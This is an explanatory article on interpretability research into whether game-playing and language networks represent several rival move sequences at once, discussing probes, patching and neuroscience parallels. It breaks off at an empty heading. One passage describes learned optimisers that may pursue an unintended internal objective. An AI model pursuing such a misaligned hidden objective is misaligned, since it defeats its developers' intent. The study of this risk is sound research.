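# Whether Trained Networks Hold Several Candidate Moves or Plans at Once

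## Game-playing networks and how their activations are read

A neural network that plays a board game takes in a position and outputs a probability for every legal move. In between, it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, and researchers in interpretability (the study of what trained networks compute internally) have found ways to read some of them. The output does not show whether the activations hold several possible moves or plans at once or only the one the network ends up favouring, but researchers can investigate this by reading them.

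A chess position with few pieces illustrates the question. White has a king on g1, a rook on e4 and pawns on f2, g2 and h2. Black has a king on g8, a bishop on e7, a knight on a4 and pawns on f7, g7 and h7. It is White's turn. Nothing defends the bishop or the knight, so the rook can take either without being recaptured. If it takes the bishop, it threatens checkmate on e8. If it takes the knight, it can then give check on a8, which the bishop can block.

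Suppose a chess network gives 60% to taking the bishop and 35% to taking the knight, and plays the first. The 35% has at least two possible explanations. The activations might contain a line for each capture, with the knight line including the capture, Black's likely reply and the rook check on a8. Or they might contain only the bishop line, and the 35% might reflect a simple regularity, that capturing undefended pieces is usually good. The output is identical in both cases, so telling them apart requires examining the activations. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) collects 609 puzzles in which a strong chess network gives each of two first moves a probability of at least 30%.

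Chess players often count a move by White and a move by Black as one. Researchers who study these networks count each side's move separately, so in the knight line the capture is the first move, Black's reply is the second, and the check on a8 is the third.

### One forward pass through a chess network

A policy network maps a position to a probability for each legal move, and a forward pass is one run of the network from input to output. Most of the chess evidence comes from the policy network of Leela Chess Zero (Leela), a freely available chess engine. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) used a 15-layer version, and later researchers kept to it. That paper reports 109 million parameters, while *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) reports about 95 million for the same network.

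Leela is a transformer, like most language models, but it processes the 64 squares of the board instead of words or word fragments. The input lists what stands on each square, plus a few facts such as castling rights. The original network also takes in the seven preceding positions. Jenner and colleagues retrained it slightly to work from the current position alone, because they wanted to feed it altered boards, which have no history. The network first turns each square's entry into a list of 768 numbers, and its 15 layers then revise these lists in turn.

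Each layer has a feed-forward part, which processes every square separately, and an attention part, whose 24 heads move information between squares in parallel. Each head computes a 64-by-64 table of weights, in which the entry for squares a and b sets how much of the information on b flows to a. Every square in Leela can receive information from every other, whereas a word in a typical language model can receive it only from earlier words. A single layer can therefore bring information about the rook on e4 to the bishop's square, e7, and later layers can pass on the result of combining the two.

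At the end, Leela gives each move, defined by its source and target squares, a score called a logit. It discards illegal moves and converts the remaining scores into probabilities. The score for a move depends only on the final activations at its two squares. Jenner and colleagues therefore guessed that activations in the middle of the network might represent future moves at those moves' own squares. The guess held up for target squares, as a later section describes.

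A second output, the value head, shares the same 15 layers and estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss.

### The tree search around the network

When Leela plays as a full engine, the policy network does not have the last word. Like AlphaZero, the chess, shogi and Go program that DeepMind published in 2018, the engine wraps its network in a tree search, an ordinary program that explores possible continuations one position at a time. For every legal move in a position, Sandmann and colleagues explain, the program stores the network's probability P, the number of visits so far N, and the average value Q of the positions it has reached through that move. On each round it starts from the current position and repeatedly follows the move with the highest

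Q + c · P · √(visits to all moves in the position) / (1 + N),

where c is a number that grows slowly with the visits. When it reaches a position that it has not evaluated yet, it runs the network once, stores the new probabilities, and passes the estimated value back up the path, flipping the sign at each step because a good position for one side is a bad one for the other. At the end the engine plays the move with the most visits.

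In the rook position, suppose the program has visited the bishop capture eight times and the knight capture once, with an average value of 0.7 for each, and that c is 1.5. The bishop capture scores 0.7 + 1.5 × 0.6 × 3 / 9, or 1.0. The knight capture scores 0.7 + 1.5 × 0.35 × 3 / 2, or about 1.49, so the program explores the knight capture next. The tree holds rival lines in memory, each with its own visit count and value, and anyone can print them out.

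Researchers who ask about internal search leave out the tree search because people wrote it and know what it does, while the network's own computation came out of training. Leela's policy network is trained to predict the search's final visit counts, so in one forward pass it has to anticipate the result of a comparison that took the search many passes. This training favors any internal look-ahead that fits into 15 layers, but the network may not have learned any, since very good pattern recognition would also predict visit counts well.

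The network is strong enough on its own to be worth explaining. Jenner and colleagues cite a bot on the chess site Lichess that used only a slightly smaller Leela policy network and reached ratings above 2600 in two categories of game. That is well below the best humans but far above most amateurs. Sandmann and colleagues ran the 15-layer network on the same site and measured ratings of 2099 to 2306, depending on the time limit. Their bot played only other bots and chose its first five moves partly at random, so it is hard to say how much of the gap between the two bots' ratings reflects a difference in playing strength.

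### Sokoban, and networks that compute in ticks

The other main source of evidence is Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player walks around a grid with walls and has to get every box onto a storage square, called a target. Walking into a box pushes it one square ahead if that square is free. The player can push only one box at a time and can never pull, so a box in a corner stays there, and one careless push can make a level unsolvable. This makes Sokoban a common test of planning. Researchers mostly use an 8 by 8 grid with four boxes and four targets.

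In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban. The agent is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, an architecture that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It learned from reward over 250 million steps of play and is "model-free", meaning that its designers gave it no separate model of how the game works. They also gave it no tree search. Each of its three layers keeps 32 numbers for every square of the grid, so researchers know which square a given activation belongs to, as they do in Leela.

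Unlike Leela, this agent is recurrent, meaning its layers keep a state from one run to the next. At each step, it receives the board once and runs its three layers three times before it acts, with the same weights and an updated state each time. Each of these repetitions is called a tick. Guez and colleagues found that the extra ticks made these agents better at the game. That looks like a benefit from thinking longer, but on its own it would also fit a network that refines a rule of thumb in several passes. Researchers can also read the state after each tick and follow how it changes before the agent moves.

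### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a given property from a network's activations while keeping the network fixed. The simplest kind, a linear probe, has a list of weights w_k for each possible answer k. It scores each answer by multiplying the activations g by the matching weights in w_k and adding the products, then picks the answer with the highest score.

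Bush and colleagues tested whether the Sokoban agent's state contained its future pushes. They defined five possible labels for each square: the next box to leave it goes up, down, left or right, or no box leaves it again. They let the agent play 3,000 episodes, labelled the squares according to what happened, and trained a probe to predict each square's label from its 32 activations. The probe has 32 × 5 = 160 weights. The labels record only what the agent went on to do, which matters a good deal when the question is about moves it did not make.

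If the input contains enough information and the probe is flexible enough, the probe may compute the answer itself, and its accuracy would then be weak evidence about the network. To control for this, Bush and colleagues trained comparison probes on the raw board, and Jenner and colleagues trained theirs on a copy of Leela with random weights. The relevant measure is how much more accurate the main probe is than the comparison probe.

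Even a large margin shows only that the activations contain the information, not that the network uses it. In Leela, for example, Cruz's probes could recover the opponent's replies, but intervening on the squares of those replies had no strong direct effect on the move the network chose.

### Activation patching and log odds

Activation patching tests whether a network uses a piece of information by replacing one activation with its value from a run on an altered input and measuring how the output changes. In one chess puzzle used by Jenner and colleagues, White wins by moving a knight to g6. Black's only answer is to take it with a pawn, and a white rook then checkmates on h4. The researchers make a second, "corrupted" board with a small change on h6 and run the network on both boards. They then rerun the original board, but at one layer they overwrite the 768 numbers for one square with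 those from the corrupted run and let the run continue. If the probability of the knight move drops sharply, the activations they replaced carried information that differs between the two boards and that the output depends on. They repeat this for every square and layer. In this puzzle, the largest effect is on h6 in the early layers and shifts in the middle layers to h4, the square the rook later moves to.

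The result depends heavily on how the board is corrupted. A drastic change alters almost every activation, which makes the result uninformative. Jenner and colleagues generated many small changes per position, such as adding or removing one pawn, and used a far weaker chess network as a filter. They kept changes that cut the probability of the formerly best move below 10% in Leela but lowered its log odds by at most 0.2 in the weak network. Such a change matters for reasons the weak network does not detect, so it is more likely to affect look-ahead than some crude feature of the board.

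The effect of an intervention is measured by the log odds reduction, the amount by which the log odds of a move fall. The odds of a move with probability p are p / (1 − p), and the log odds are the natural logarithm of that, so a probability of 50% has odds of 1 and log odds of 0. Patching the square of the third move in layer 10 reduced the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average. A reduction of that size takes a move from 50% to 13%, from 90% to 58%, or from 5% to 0.8%. The log odds scale is used because a difference in percentage points would make the last of these effects look negligible.

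A negative log odds reduction means that the move became more likely. In the rook position, if overwriting the activations on a8, the square of the check that follows the knight capture, made the bishop capture more likely, that would be some evidence that information about the knight line had been making the bishop capture less likely.

### Ablation

Ablation is a cruder method that uses no second board. The researcher sets an activation or an attention weight to zero and compares the output before and after. Jenner and colleagues zeroed a single weight in one attention head, the one through which the target square of the first move receives information from the target square of the third. In more than a tenth of their puzzles, this lowered the log odds of the correct move by over 1.5, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18%.

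The entry may rarely be zero in normal play, so some of the damage could come from disturbing the network in general. The researchers therefore also zeroed the head's other 4,095 entries together, which did much less damage.

While a probe shows only that information is readable from a network's activations, a successful intervention shows that the network uses it. A failed intervention is weaker evidence that the network doesn't. As Cruz notes, patching one component at a time can miss an effect spread over several, so the opponent's replies in his experiments may still matter indirectly.

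### Why internal comparison matters

Whether trained networks search internally has been a concern in AI safety since Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) argued, in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, that training could produce a network that is itself an optimiser. Such a network would search through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. It would acquire this objective because it worked in training, not because anyone specified it, and the objective could differ from the intended one in other settings. Their toy example is an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, it might go to the doors or competently navigate to the red objects.

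Behaviour alone cannot settle whether a system is an optimiser in this sense. As Hubinger and colleagues point out, a bottle cap keeps water in the bottle but runs no search. The evidence has to come from the internal computation, and researchers most often require a comparison between alternatives. Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning only if it forms plans and evaluates them by their predicted consequences. Jenner and colleagues use "search" to mean comparing several lines of play, and say they did not test for it. Their experiments follow only the best line in each puzzle.

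## What it means to hold several candidates at once

In the rook position, a network that gives the bishop capture 60% and the knight capture 35% could be in at least five different internal states.

To compare the two captures, suppose Black answers either one by pushing a pawn to h6, which gives the king a way off the back rank. If White took the bishop, the rook then goes to a7 and attacks the knight. If White took the knight, the rook goes to a8 and gives check. Written as target squares, the bishop line is e7, h6, a7 and the knight line is a4, h6, a8.

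### Five cases

In the simplest case, the network holds *one line*. Its activations contain e7, h6 and a7, but nothing about what follows the knight capture. The capture's 35% comes from a rule of thumb that takes less computation.

The network might instead hold *scored first moves*. Some middle layer would contain a high score for the bishop capture, a lower one for the knight capture and perhaps very low ones for the other moves, but no continuation for any of them.

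Holding *parallel lines* means that the activations at a single layer contain both the line e7, h6, a7 and the line a4, h6, a8, including which squares belong to which line. A network that only marks e7, a4, a7 and a8 as important has not stored two lines, because nothing records that a8 goes with the knight capture. Representing which squares go together is called binding, and it uses some of the activations' capacity.

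With *successive lines*, the network works out one continuation after the other. Layer 6 might contain the knight line and layer 9 the bishop line, or a recurrent network might work them out on different ticks. To compare the two, the network only needs to keep a single number for how good the first line was. Many ordinary chess programs examine lines one at a time and remember the best value so far. A network could compare two lines this way without holding both at once.

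Finally, the activations may hold *parts of one plan*. Suppose that after taking the bishop, White wants to move the rook to a7 and a pawn to h3, in either order, so that the white king also has an escape square. The activations then hold both a7 and h3 as future moves, but the two don't compete, and White will normally play both. The Sokoban agent that Bush and colleagues studied extends the routes of several boxes at the same time. Those routes are usually parts of one plan, since the agent has to move all four boxes.

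A network holds rival plans at once in the full sense only if it represents several lines in parallel. A network could also mix the cases, for example by storing one line in full and only scores for everything else. Finding scored first moves is informative only before the last layer, because the last layer always produces a score for each legal move.

The table lists what each case would look like in the rook position. These predictions assume an accurate probe for the target square of the third move, a patch that removes only the information at one square in one layer, and a network that uses the information it stores.

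| Case | What the middle layers store | What the third-move probe finds | How patching changes the bishop capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| One line | e7, h6, a7 | a7 | a7 makes it less likely; a8 does nothing |
| Scored first moves | Scores for e7 and a4 | Nothing above chance | Neither a7 nor a8 does anything |
| Parallel lines | e7, h6, a7 and a4, h6, a8 | a7 and a8 in the same layer | a7 makes it less likely; a8 makes it more likely |
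| Successive lines | a4, h6, a8 in layer 6; e7, h6, a7 in layer 9 | a8 in layer 6; a7 in layer 9 | a8 makes it more likely in layer 6; a7 makes it less likely in layer 9 |
| Parts of one plan | e7, h6, then a7 and h3 | a7 and h3 in the same layer | a7 and h3 each make it less likely |

### A spread-out move distribution

The probabilities of 60% and 35% show only that the network scored both captures well as first moves, not that it considered both. The scores may not appear before the last layer.

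Training alone can produce such a split, because Leela learns to predict the tree search's visit counts. Suppose the search gave an average of 60% of its visits to the capture that threatened mate and 35% to the other capture in similar training positions. A network that recognizes the type of position and reproduces these averages will output the right split without representing Black's reply to either move.

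*Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026), a paper on testing language models for representations of possible futures, makes a related distinction. A probability distribution represents several possibilities in a sense, but the important question is whether the model encodes what would follow from each action. In the rook position, the output contains one number for the knight capture, and that number does not refer to a8.

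A concentrated distribution is also no evidence against parallel lines, because a network could work out both lines in full, find that one loses, and give the other 99% probability. Puzzles like Cruz's, with two likely first moves, are a reasonable place to look for rival lines, but finding out whether the network computes them requires examining its activations.

### Tests that confuse the cases

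The most common experiment is to patch the continuation of the move that the network plays. In the rook position, that means patching a7 and checking whether the bishop capture becomes less likely. A clear effect rules out scored first moves, but it doesn't distinguish between the other four cases, because all of them contain a7 and use it. Jenner and colleagues ran this kind of experiment when they patched the third move's square. Their result is good evidence that Leela looks ahead along the best line, but it fits a network that holds one line just as well as one that holds several.

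Patching the rival's first move, on a4, cannot distinguish a network that computes parallel lines from one that only scores first moves. Suppose that patching a4 takes the knight capture from 35% to almost zero and that the other moves share the freed probability in proportion. The bishop capture then rises from 60% to about 92%, a log odds reduction of about −2.08. This large effect would appear even if the network never looked past the first move, because probabilities sum to one.

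The better target is a8, an empty square that no white piece can reach on the first move. It should matter mainly if the network has followed the knight capture further. Even then, the bishop capture's probability may rise only because the knight capture lost support. To test whether the knight line affects the bishop capture's own score, a researcher can compare the bishop capture's probability with that of a third move, such as a quiet king move. Renormalizing the probabilities leaves the ratio between those two moves unchanged. If the ratio changes, the knight line was affecting the score of the bishop capture or of the king move, and repeating the comparison with a few different reference moves would show which.

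Probe results depend heavily on which layers the researcher reads. If she reads only layer 9, a network that holds successive lines seems to hold just one. If she pools the layers and counts every square that appears in any of them, the same network seems to hold parallel lines. Two future squares in a single layer can also belong either to rival lines or to one plan. Patching can distinguish these two cases, since a7 and h3 both support the bishop capture, while a7 and a8 have opposite effects.

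A probe can also recover a rival path that the network never stored by deducing it from the path the network did store. Sion encountered this problem with Gemma-4-31B-it, a language model. The model read a list of rules describing a small network of states, with two possible first actions, and had to answer A or B. Sion then trained probes on the activations just before the answer to identify the second state on the path the model did not choose. The best probe got both problems in a related pair right about 69% of the time. A control that identified the second state on the *chosen* path and then named the other one did better, at about 82%, because there were only two states at that depth. The 69% could therefore have come from a model that represented only its chosen path.

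Sion then built pairs of problems in which this deduction couldn't work. The unchosen branch contained two chains of states, one leading to a reward and one to a dead end, and the two problems in a pair differed only in which chain led to the reward. The model's choice and the list of candidate states stayed the same. The probe picked the right chain 52.1% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The same kind of probe read the continuation of the chosen path with 75.6% accuracy, so the near-chance result wasn't simply due to a weak probe.

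That model seems to hold only one line, but the evidence is thin. When the rules that differed came earlier in the prompt, accuracy on the unchosen path rose to 70.3%, so some information about that path was readable under some conditions. Sion treats these results as exploratory and doesn't conclude that the model lacked the alternative.

### The averaging problem

Individual probe outputs and patches are noisy, so researchers average over many positions. Averaging can make it look as if a network held two lines at once when it never did.

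A hypothetical test has 1,000 positions, each with two good lines, A and B, and one probe for each line. Each probe fires in 90% of the positions where the network holds its line and in 10% of those where it doesn't, and the two probes' errors are independent. One network holds only line A in 500 positions and only line B in the other 500. Another holds both lines in 500 positions and neither in the rest.

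| Network | Probe A fires | Probe B fires | Both fire in the same position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always exactly one line | 500 | 500 | 90 |
| Both lines in half the positions | 500 | 500 | 410 |

The averages are identical. In the first network, probe A fires in 450 of the 500 positions that contain line A and in 50 of the positions that don't. A paper that reported only the first two columns could truthfully say that both lines are readable far more often than the probes' false alarms would explain, even if the network never held both lines at once.

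A joint readout within one input settles the question. The researcher applies both probes to the same activations from the same position and counts how often both fire. She then compares this count with the 90 expected from false alarms alone and the 810 expected if the network held both lines at every position. Without these reference counts, a joint count of 90 could look like a small but real number of positions with two lines.

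Averages do settle the question when they are high enough. If perfect probes found line A in 70% of positions and line B in 60%, they would have to find both in at least 30%. In general, the share of positions with both lines is at least the sum of the two shares minus one. When the two shares add up to one or less, as they do in the table, the averages don't guarantee any overlap.

Patching has the same weakness. Suppose that patching line A's continuation changes the log odds by 2 in half the positions and has no effect in the others, and that patching line B's continuation does the same only in the other half. Both lines then show an average effect of 1, although no single position depends on both. Researchers would need to report how many positions show both effects.

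### One reach plan or two in monkey premotor cortex

Neuroscientists have debated the same question about monkeys. In *Neural correlates of reaching decisions in dorsal premotor cortex*, Cisek and Kalaska (2005) recorded from a brain area that helps to prepare reaching movements. A monkey saw two possible targets and had to wait for a cue showing which was correct. Of the direction-sensitive cells involved in the task, 43% fired if either target lay near their preferred direction, and the population as a whole carried two directional signals at once. After the cue, the signal for the correct target grew and the other was suppressed. Cisek and Kalaska concluded that the brain first specifies several reaches and then eliminates all but one.

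This became a common view. In *Uncertainty leads to persistent effects on reach representations in dorsal premotor cortex*, Dekleva, Ramkumar and colleagues (2016) still wrote that the area "appears to represent all possible actions simultaneously". But in *Single reach plans in dorsal premotor cortex during a two-target task*, Dekleva, Kording and Miller (2018) pointed out that the supporting studies had recorded with single electrodes and averaged over trials, which assumes that the brain does the same thing on every trial.

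Researchers implanted arrays of 96 electrodes in two macaques and recorded many neurons at once, so they could estimate a monkey's plan on a single trial. Two targets appeared on opposite sides of a central point and disappeared, then one reappeared as the cue. When the researchers averaged over trials, they saw raised activity for both directions, as earlier studies had.

The single-trial test used one-target trials to learn which pattern of activity goes with each reach direction. On two-target trials, it measured how close the activity during the wait came to the patterns for both directions, and combined the two measurements into an index from 0 (one direction) to 1 (both). The researchers checked that the index would detect a brain that represents both reaches by simulating two kinds, one with responses to both targets and one with the average of the two responses.

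| Activity during the wait | Share above 0.2, monkey C | Share above 0.2, monkey M |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, both reaches represented | 84% | 87% |
| Real, two targets | 6% | 3% |
| Real, one target | 3% | 1% |

The trials with two targets look almost like the trials with one, so on nearly every trial the monkeys had a single plan. The decoded plans also agreed with behavior. When no cue came and the monkey had to pick a target itself, the early plan largely predicted where it went.

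The averages had looked different because the monkeys began with the same target in a given pair about 75% of the time. Cisek and Kalaska had run a control for the possibility that a monkey guesses one target and switches if it is wrong, but the control works only if the guesses are evenly split. When Dekleva and colleagues simulated a monkey that almost always starts with the same target, the control wrongly indicated two plans. A neuron tuned to that target fires early in nearly every trial, including those in which the monkey later reaches for the other one, so in the average it seems to respond to both options.

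A chess network probably favors certain moves too, since some kinds look attractive at first sight. As an equivalent of the simulated brains, a researcher could build artificial activations that contain two lines, for example by combining runs on two positions that each have only one good line. The researcher could then check that both probes fire on these activations before drawing conclusions from their failure to fire together on real positions. Such a mixture may not resemble how a network would represent two lines, but without some positive control, a low joint count is weak evidence that the network doesn't hold two lines at once.

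The 2018 result doesn't prove that Cisek and Kalaska's monkeys held one plan. Dekleva and colleagues note that their own task needed no memorization and had loose time limits, which may have encouraged a simpler strategy, and that long training might produce double plans. Even if Cisek and Kalaska were right, their monkeys would have held the equivalent of scored first moves. A reach is a single action, and neither experiment tested what the monkey expected to do after it.

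### Alternating paths in the rat hippocampus

Rats in a maze provide a case with continuations, because a path has a beginning and an end. The hippocampus contains place cells, which fire when the animal is at a particular location, so researchers can estimate which location the activity of many cells represents. Johnson and Redish (2007), in *Neural Ensembles in CA3 Transiently Encode Paths Forward of the Animal*, did this while rats ran through mazes with T-shaped choice points. As the rats decided which way to go, the represented location moved ahead of the animal, first down one path and then down the other. In terms of the five cases, these are successive lines.

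Kay, Chung and colleagues (2020), in *Constant Sub-second Cycling between Representations of Possible Futures in the Hippocampus*, found a more regular version of this. Their rats ran toward a fork with a left and a right arm. At times the activity switched between representing one arm and the other eight times a second, with one arm per cycle of about 125 milliseconds. The researchers counted a period as alternating if the switching lasted at least four cycles. They found 141 such periods and tested each one separately, and 93 were unlikely to be chance. The alternation often occurred while the rats were running, without visible hesitation.

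Here the averaging problem appears within a single trial. One second of steady alternation contains four left cycles and four right cycles, so averaging over that second would make both arms appear at half strength. Reading one trial at a time was enough for the monkeys, but this readout has to fit inside one cycle. For a network, that means reading a single layer or tick.

Kay and colleagues also found that the decoded activity did not reliably predict which arm the rat would take, so the alternation alone doesn't show that the rats used it to choose.

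In the rat, one path replaces the other, but each layer of a transformer like Leela adds to the numbers it receives. A knight line from layer 6 therefore stays readable in layer 9 unless some layer removes it, and a transformer that works out its lines one after another could end up holding them at the same time. A joint readout at each layer would show the order in which the lines appeared and whether the earlier one was still there.

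## The single best line in Leela Chess Zero

In the first study in this line of research, Jenner and colleagues looked for a single sequence of moves per position. They asked whether Leela's policy network uses moves it would play later to choose its current move. To test this, they needed positions in which they already knew which later moves to look for. They built their dataset around that requirement, which limits what their results can show about rival lines.

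### Choosing the puzzles

They began with about 900,000 puzzles that Lichess had extracted automatically from human games. In each puzzle, the side to move has an advantage that only one move preserves. The dataset also lists each puzzle's principal line, the best moves for both sides, and they used puzzles whose line is at least three moves long.

Jenner and colleagues then removed the easy puzzles by running a much weaker chess network, with 390,000 parameters, and dropping any puzzle in which it gave more than 10% probability to one of the player's correct moves. A position that such a small network can solve probably doesn't require look-ahead. They also dropped puzzles in which Leela gave any of the player's correct moves less than 50%. When Leela gets a puzzle wrong, it may be following some other line, and there are too many wrong lines to guess which one. Finally, the weak network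 had to give the opponent's reply at least 50%. If the opponent had two good replies, the player's next move would depend on which one came, so a probe would have no single right answer. About 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5%, remained. Cruz, who reused this dataset, gives stricter thresholds for the weak network, 5% and 70%.

The dataset excludes any position with two good first moves, such as the rook position from the earlier sections, where both captures win a piece. The filter allows positions in which Leela is almost undecided between the winning move and a bad one, say 55% to 40%. But the dataset lists no continuation for the bad move, so none of the experiments test for one.

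The filter also selects for sacrifices. In 83% of the puzzles it keeps, the first two moves end on the same square, compared with 47% before filtering, often because the player offers a piece and the opponent takes it. The effects described below are generally much weaker in the other 17%. In a post about his paper with colleagues, Jenner says the mechanisms also seemed much rarer in random positions, though he calls this anecdotal.

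### Patching the third move's square

Patching the third move's target square in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average. For comparison, Jenner and colleagues took the square with the largest effect in each puzzle, excluding the target squares of the first and third moves and the altered square. Patching that square lowered the log odds by 0.55 on average, which would reduce a 50% probability of the correct move to 37%. The third move's square had more than three times the effect, even though the comparison used the largest effect among 61 other squares in every puzzle.

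The effects vary a lot around the average. In *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, a podcast interview (Filan, 2024), Jenner said that they are often large where they occur, taking a move from 50% or 60% to about 10%, but that some puzzles show no effect. His team examined some of the puzzles with no effect by hand and could often explain them, though he conceded that this might not convince readers.

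Patching the square of the opponent's reply had no comparable effect, and Jenner and colleagues are unsure why. The reply may be obvious in these puzzles, or removing the opponent's best reply from the computation may not make the player's first move look any worse.

This experiment was very unlikely to reveal a rival line even if Leela held one. Patching detects only information that differs between the two boards, and the researchers chose each altered board to spoil the best move. A rival line that survives the alteration may have similar activations on both boards, so swapping those activations would change little. The figure of 0.55 also averages the largest reductions, so it would miss a square where patching made the correct move more likely.

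### Heads that connect the moves

If information on the third move's square influences the first move, some attention head has to carry it there. Jenner and colleagues patched the output of each of the network's 360 heads in turn, and head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had by far the largest average effect. In 29.8% of the puzzles, the largest of its 4,096 attention weights is the one that carries information from the third move's target square to the first move's. The ablation described earlier removed this weight, one of about 1.5 million attention weights in a forward pass, and lowered the correct move's log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. The head's position in the network also fits the patching results, in which the third move's square matters most around layers 10 and 11 and the first move's square dominates after layer 12.

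The ablation has a smaller effect in most puzzles, and where the first two moves have different target squares, zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights did more damage than zeroing this one. Cruz sorted the puzzles by which moves share a target square and found that L12H12 matters most when the opponent captures on the first move's square and the player's next move lands elsewhere. When all three target squares differ, as in both lines of the rook position, no single head stood out. The evidence for a specific mechanism is therefore weakest in the positions where two lines are easiest to tell apart.

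Other heads seem to compute the consequences of the third move. Jenner and colleagues inspected attention weights and identified 22 heads that mostly connect squares a knight's move apart, 27 that do the same for bishops and 29 for rooks. If Leela represents a rook that will land on h4, its rook heads could compute what that rook would attack. To test this, the researchers zeroed the weights that carry information out of the third move's target square, but only in the heads for the piece that makes the third move. They left the connection to that piece's current square intact so that the network could still represent the move itself. They used only puzzles whose principal line continues beyond the third move. In 60% of these puzzles, the log odds of the correct move fell by at least 1.5. Doing the same in the heads for other pieces, or with a random square, had little effect.

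### The bilinear probe

The researchers also trained a probe with the same structure as L12H12, which compares the activations of two squares. For every square y, it computes a score and then a probability:

s(y) = (U h_y) · (V h_t₁) + c

P(t₃ = y | t₁) = exp(s(y)) / Σ_z exp(s(z))

t₁ and t₃ are the target squares of the first and third moves, and h_y is the list of 768 activations on square y after the layer being probed. The learned matrices U and V each turn 768 numbers into 32, the dot multiplies the two resulting lists entry by entry and adds up the products, and c is a learned bias. The sum in the second formula runs over all 64 squares. In the puzzle where White wins with a knight move to g6 and a rook move to h4, t₁ is g6, and the probe is right if h4 gets the highest score. A second probe of the same form predicts which square the piece comes from, given its target.

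Jenner and colleagues trained one probe per layer on 70% of the puzzles and tested each on the rest. Accuracy for the target square mostly rises with depth and peaks at 92% after layer 12. The same kind of probe reaches 15% on a copy of Leela with random weights, and guessing among the 64 squares would give less than 2%. Some of the probe's accuracy therefore comes from the board alone, but most of it depends on what Leela has learned.

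The probe result is only correlational. Jenner told Filan that subtracting the probe's direction from the activations often hurts Leela's play, but unrelated changes to the activations can hurt it about as much. His team also had not gotten Leela to switch to a different move by adding vectors from the probe.

### Asking about a first move that Leela did not play

The probe's prediction is conditional on t₁. The researchers took t₁ from Leela's output, but the formula can be applied to any square. In the rook position, one could enter a4 instead of e7 and check whether the highest score goes to a8, where the knight line continues. Entering e7 with the same activations should give a7. If both predictions were correct in the same layer across many positions, that would be good evidence that the network holds both lines at once.

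A wrong answer would be harder to interpret. Every training puzzle has one correct first move and one correct third move, so a probe could reach 92% accuracy by finding the third move of the favored line and making little use of t₁. Such a probe would output a7 for either capture. No published study seems to include this test. Cruz's experiment on puzzles with two likely first moves used patching and ablation instead.

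Sandmann and colleagues came closest to testing whether Leela holds several lines at once. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which Leela plays the wrong move although an earlier layer favored the right one. They determined which move a layer favored by passing its activations directly to the network's output stage, skipping all later layers. A bilinear probe found the solution's third move in up to 79% of these puzzles, compared with 90% in a matching set that Leela solves. The activations can therefore contain the continuation of a first move that Leela doesn't play.

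This still doesn't show that Leela holds two lines at once. In 63.4% of such puzzles, the solution was Leela's top choice until the final feed-forward part of the last layer overturned it, so the probe may have read the line that Leela ranked first at that point. The labels also came only from the solution, so it's unclear whether the same activations held a continuation for the move Leela played.

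### Look-ahead or a learned pattern

A commenter on the post about the paper by Jenner and colleagues argued that multi-move pattern recognition would produce the same results. A network could learn that the knight move to g6 tends to win when the enemy king is on h8 and a rook can reach the h-file. It could then learn the exceptions one at a time, for instance that the move fails if a black bishop can drop back to h6 and block the check. That network would also need information about h4, and patching h4 would hurt it too. But it would fail on a combination of pieces it had never seen in training, unlike a network that worked through the moves.

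Jenner replied that Leela probably lies somewhere in the middle of a continuum between memorized patterns and a general algorithm. He pointed to the attention heads, which seem to do the same job across a wide range of positions. The reply is reasonable, but none of the experiments tests Leela on tactical patterns missing from its training. If the commenter is right, Leela has learned a set of conditions for playing the first move and only appears to represent the line.

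### The fifth and seventh moves

Cruz followed the same line to the fifth and seventh moves. For the fifth, he reused the original dataset. For the seventh, he collected about 2,200 puzzles with a principal line of exactly seven moves. To get that many, he had to loosen the filter so that the weak network could give the first move a probability of up to 20%, and he dropped the condition on its prediction of the opponent's reply.

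Patching the fifth move's target square affected the choice of first move in most kinds of five-move puzzle, though the size of the effect varied greatly. It was strongest when the opponent's fourth move captured on the square of the player's third move and the fifth move went elsewhere, and barely visible when the fifth move landed on the same square as the fourth. The effects for the third move followed the same ordering. In some five-move puzzles, L12H12 carried information directly from the fifth move's square to the first move's. Cruz concludes that Leela handles the third, fifth and seventh moves with similar mechanisms.

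The probe is less accurate for the fifth move than for the third, and for the seventh it is only slightly more accurate than on a random network. Patching the seventh move's square has a small effect in most of these puzzles. Cruz therefore places the seventh move, the player's fourth, near the limit of Leela's look-ahead. The looser filter may explain some of the weakness, since it admits easier puzzles that Leela could solve with less look-ahead.

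These results measure depth along one line, and a network could represent seven moves of it without representing a second move of any other.

### Comparison of lines

Jenner and colleagues did not test whether Leela compares lines, which they list as a limitation of their paper. In a post about the paper, Jenner describes how a network could look ahead without comparing lines. It could follow one promising line and, if that line turned out badly, fall back on a move that looks safe by some rule of thumb. He strongly suspects that Leela sometimes compares lines, but says his evidence was anecdotal and hard to turn into systematic experiments.

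He told Filan about one informal trial in which his team set up a few positions where two different first moves started a winning mating attack. When they intervened on one of the two moves, Leela's estimate of its winning chances stayed high. When they intervened on both, the estimate fell by more than the sum of the separate effects. This would be expected if Leela's evaluation depends on the better of the two options.

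The trial was never published, because suitable puzzles are hard to find automatically. The two attacks also ended in much the same way, so Leela may have represented a single finish that could follow either first move.

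## Why probes trained on the chosen move miss the alternatives

Jenner and colleagues took their probe's labels from the one winning line in each puzzle. Most researchers who probe for plans also take their labels from a single continuation. Bush and colleagues labelled the squares of a Sokoban level by what the agent did in the rest of the episode, and the probes in *Where's the Plan?* (2026) learn to predict words that a language model went on to write. With such labels, a continuation that the network worked out and dropped is labelled the same as one it never considered. If a Sokoban agent works out a route along the top wall and then pushes the box another way, the squares by the wall get the label "no box leaves this square again".

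These labels can also teach a probe to disregard a signal that would have revealed the alternative.

### A worked example

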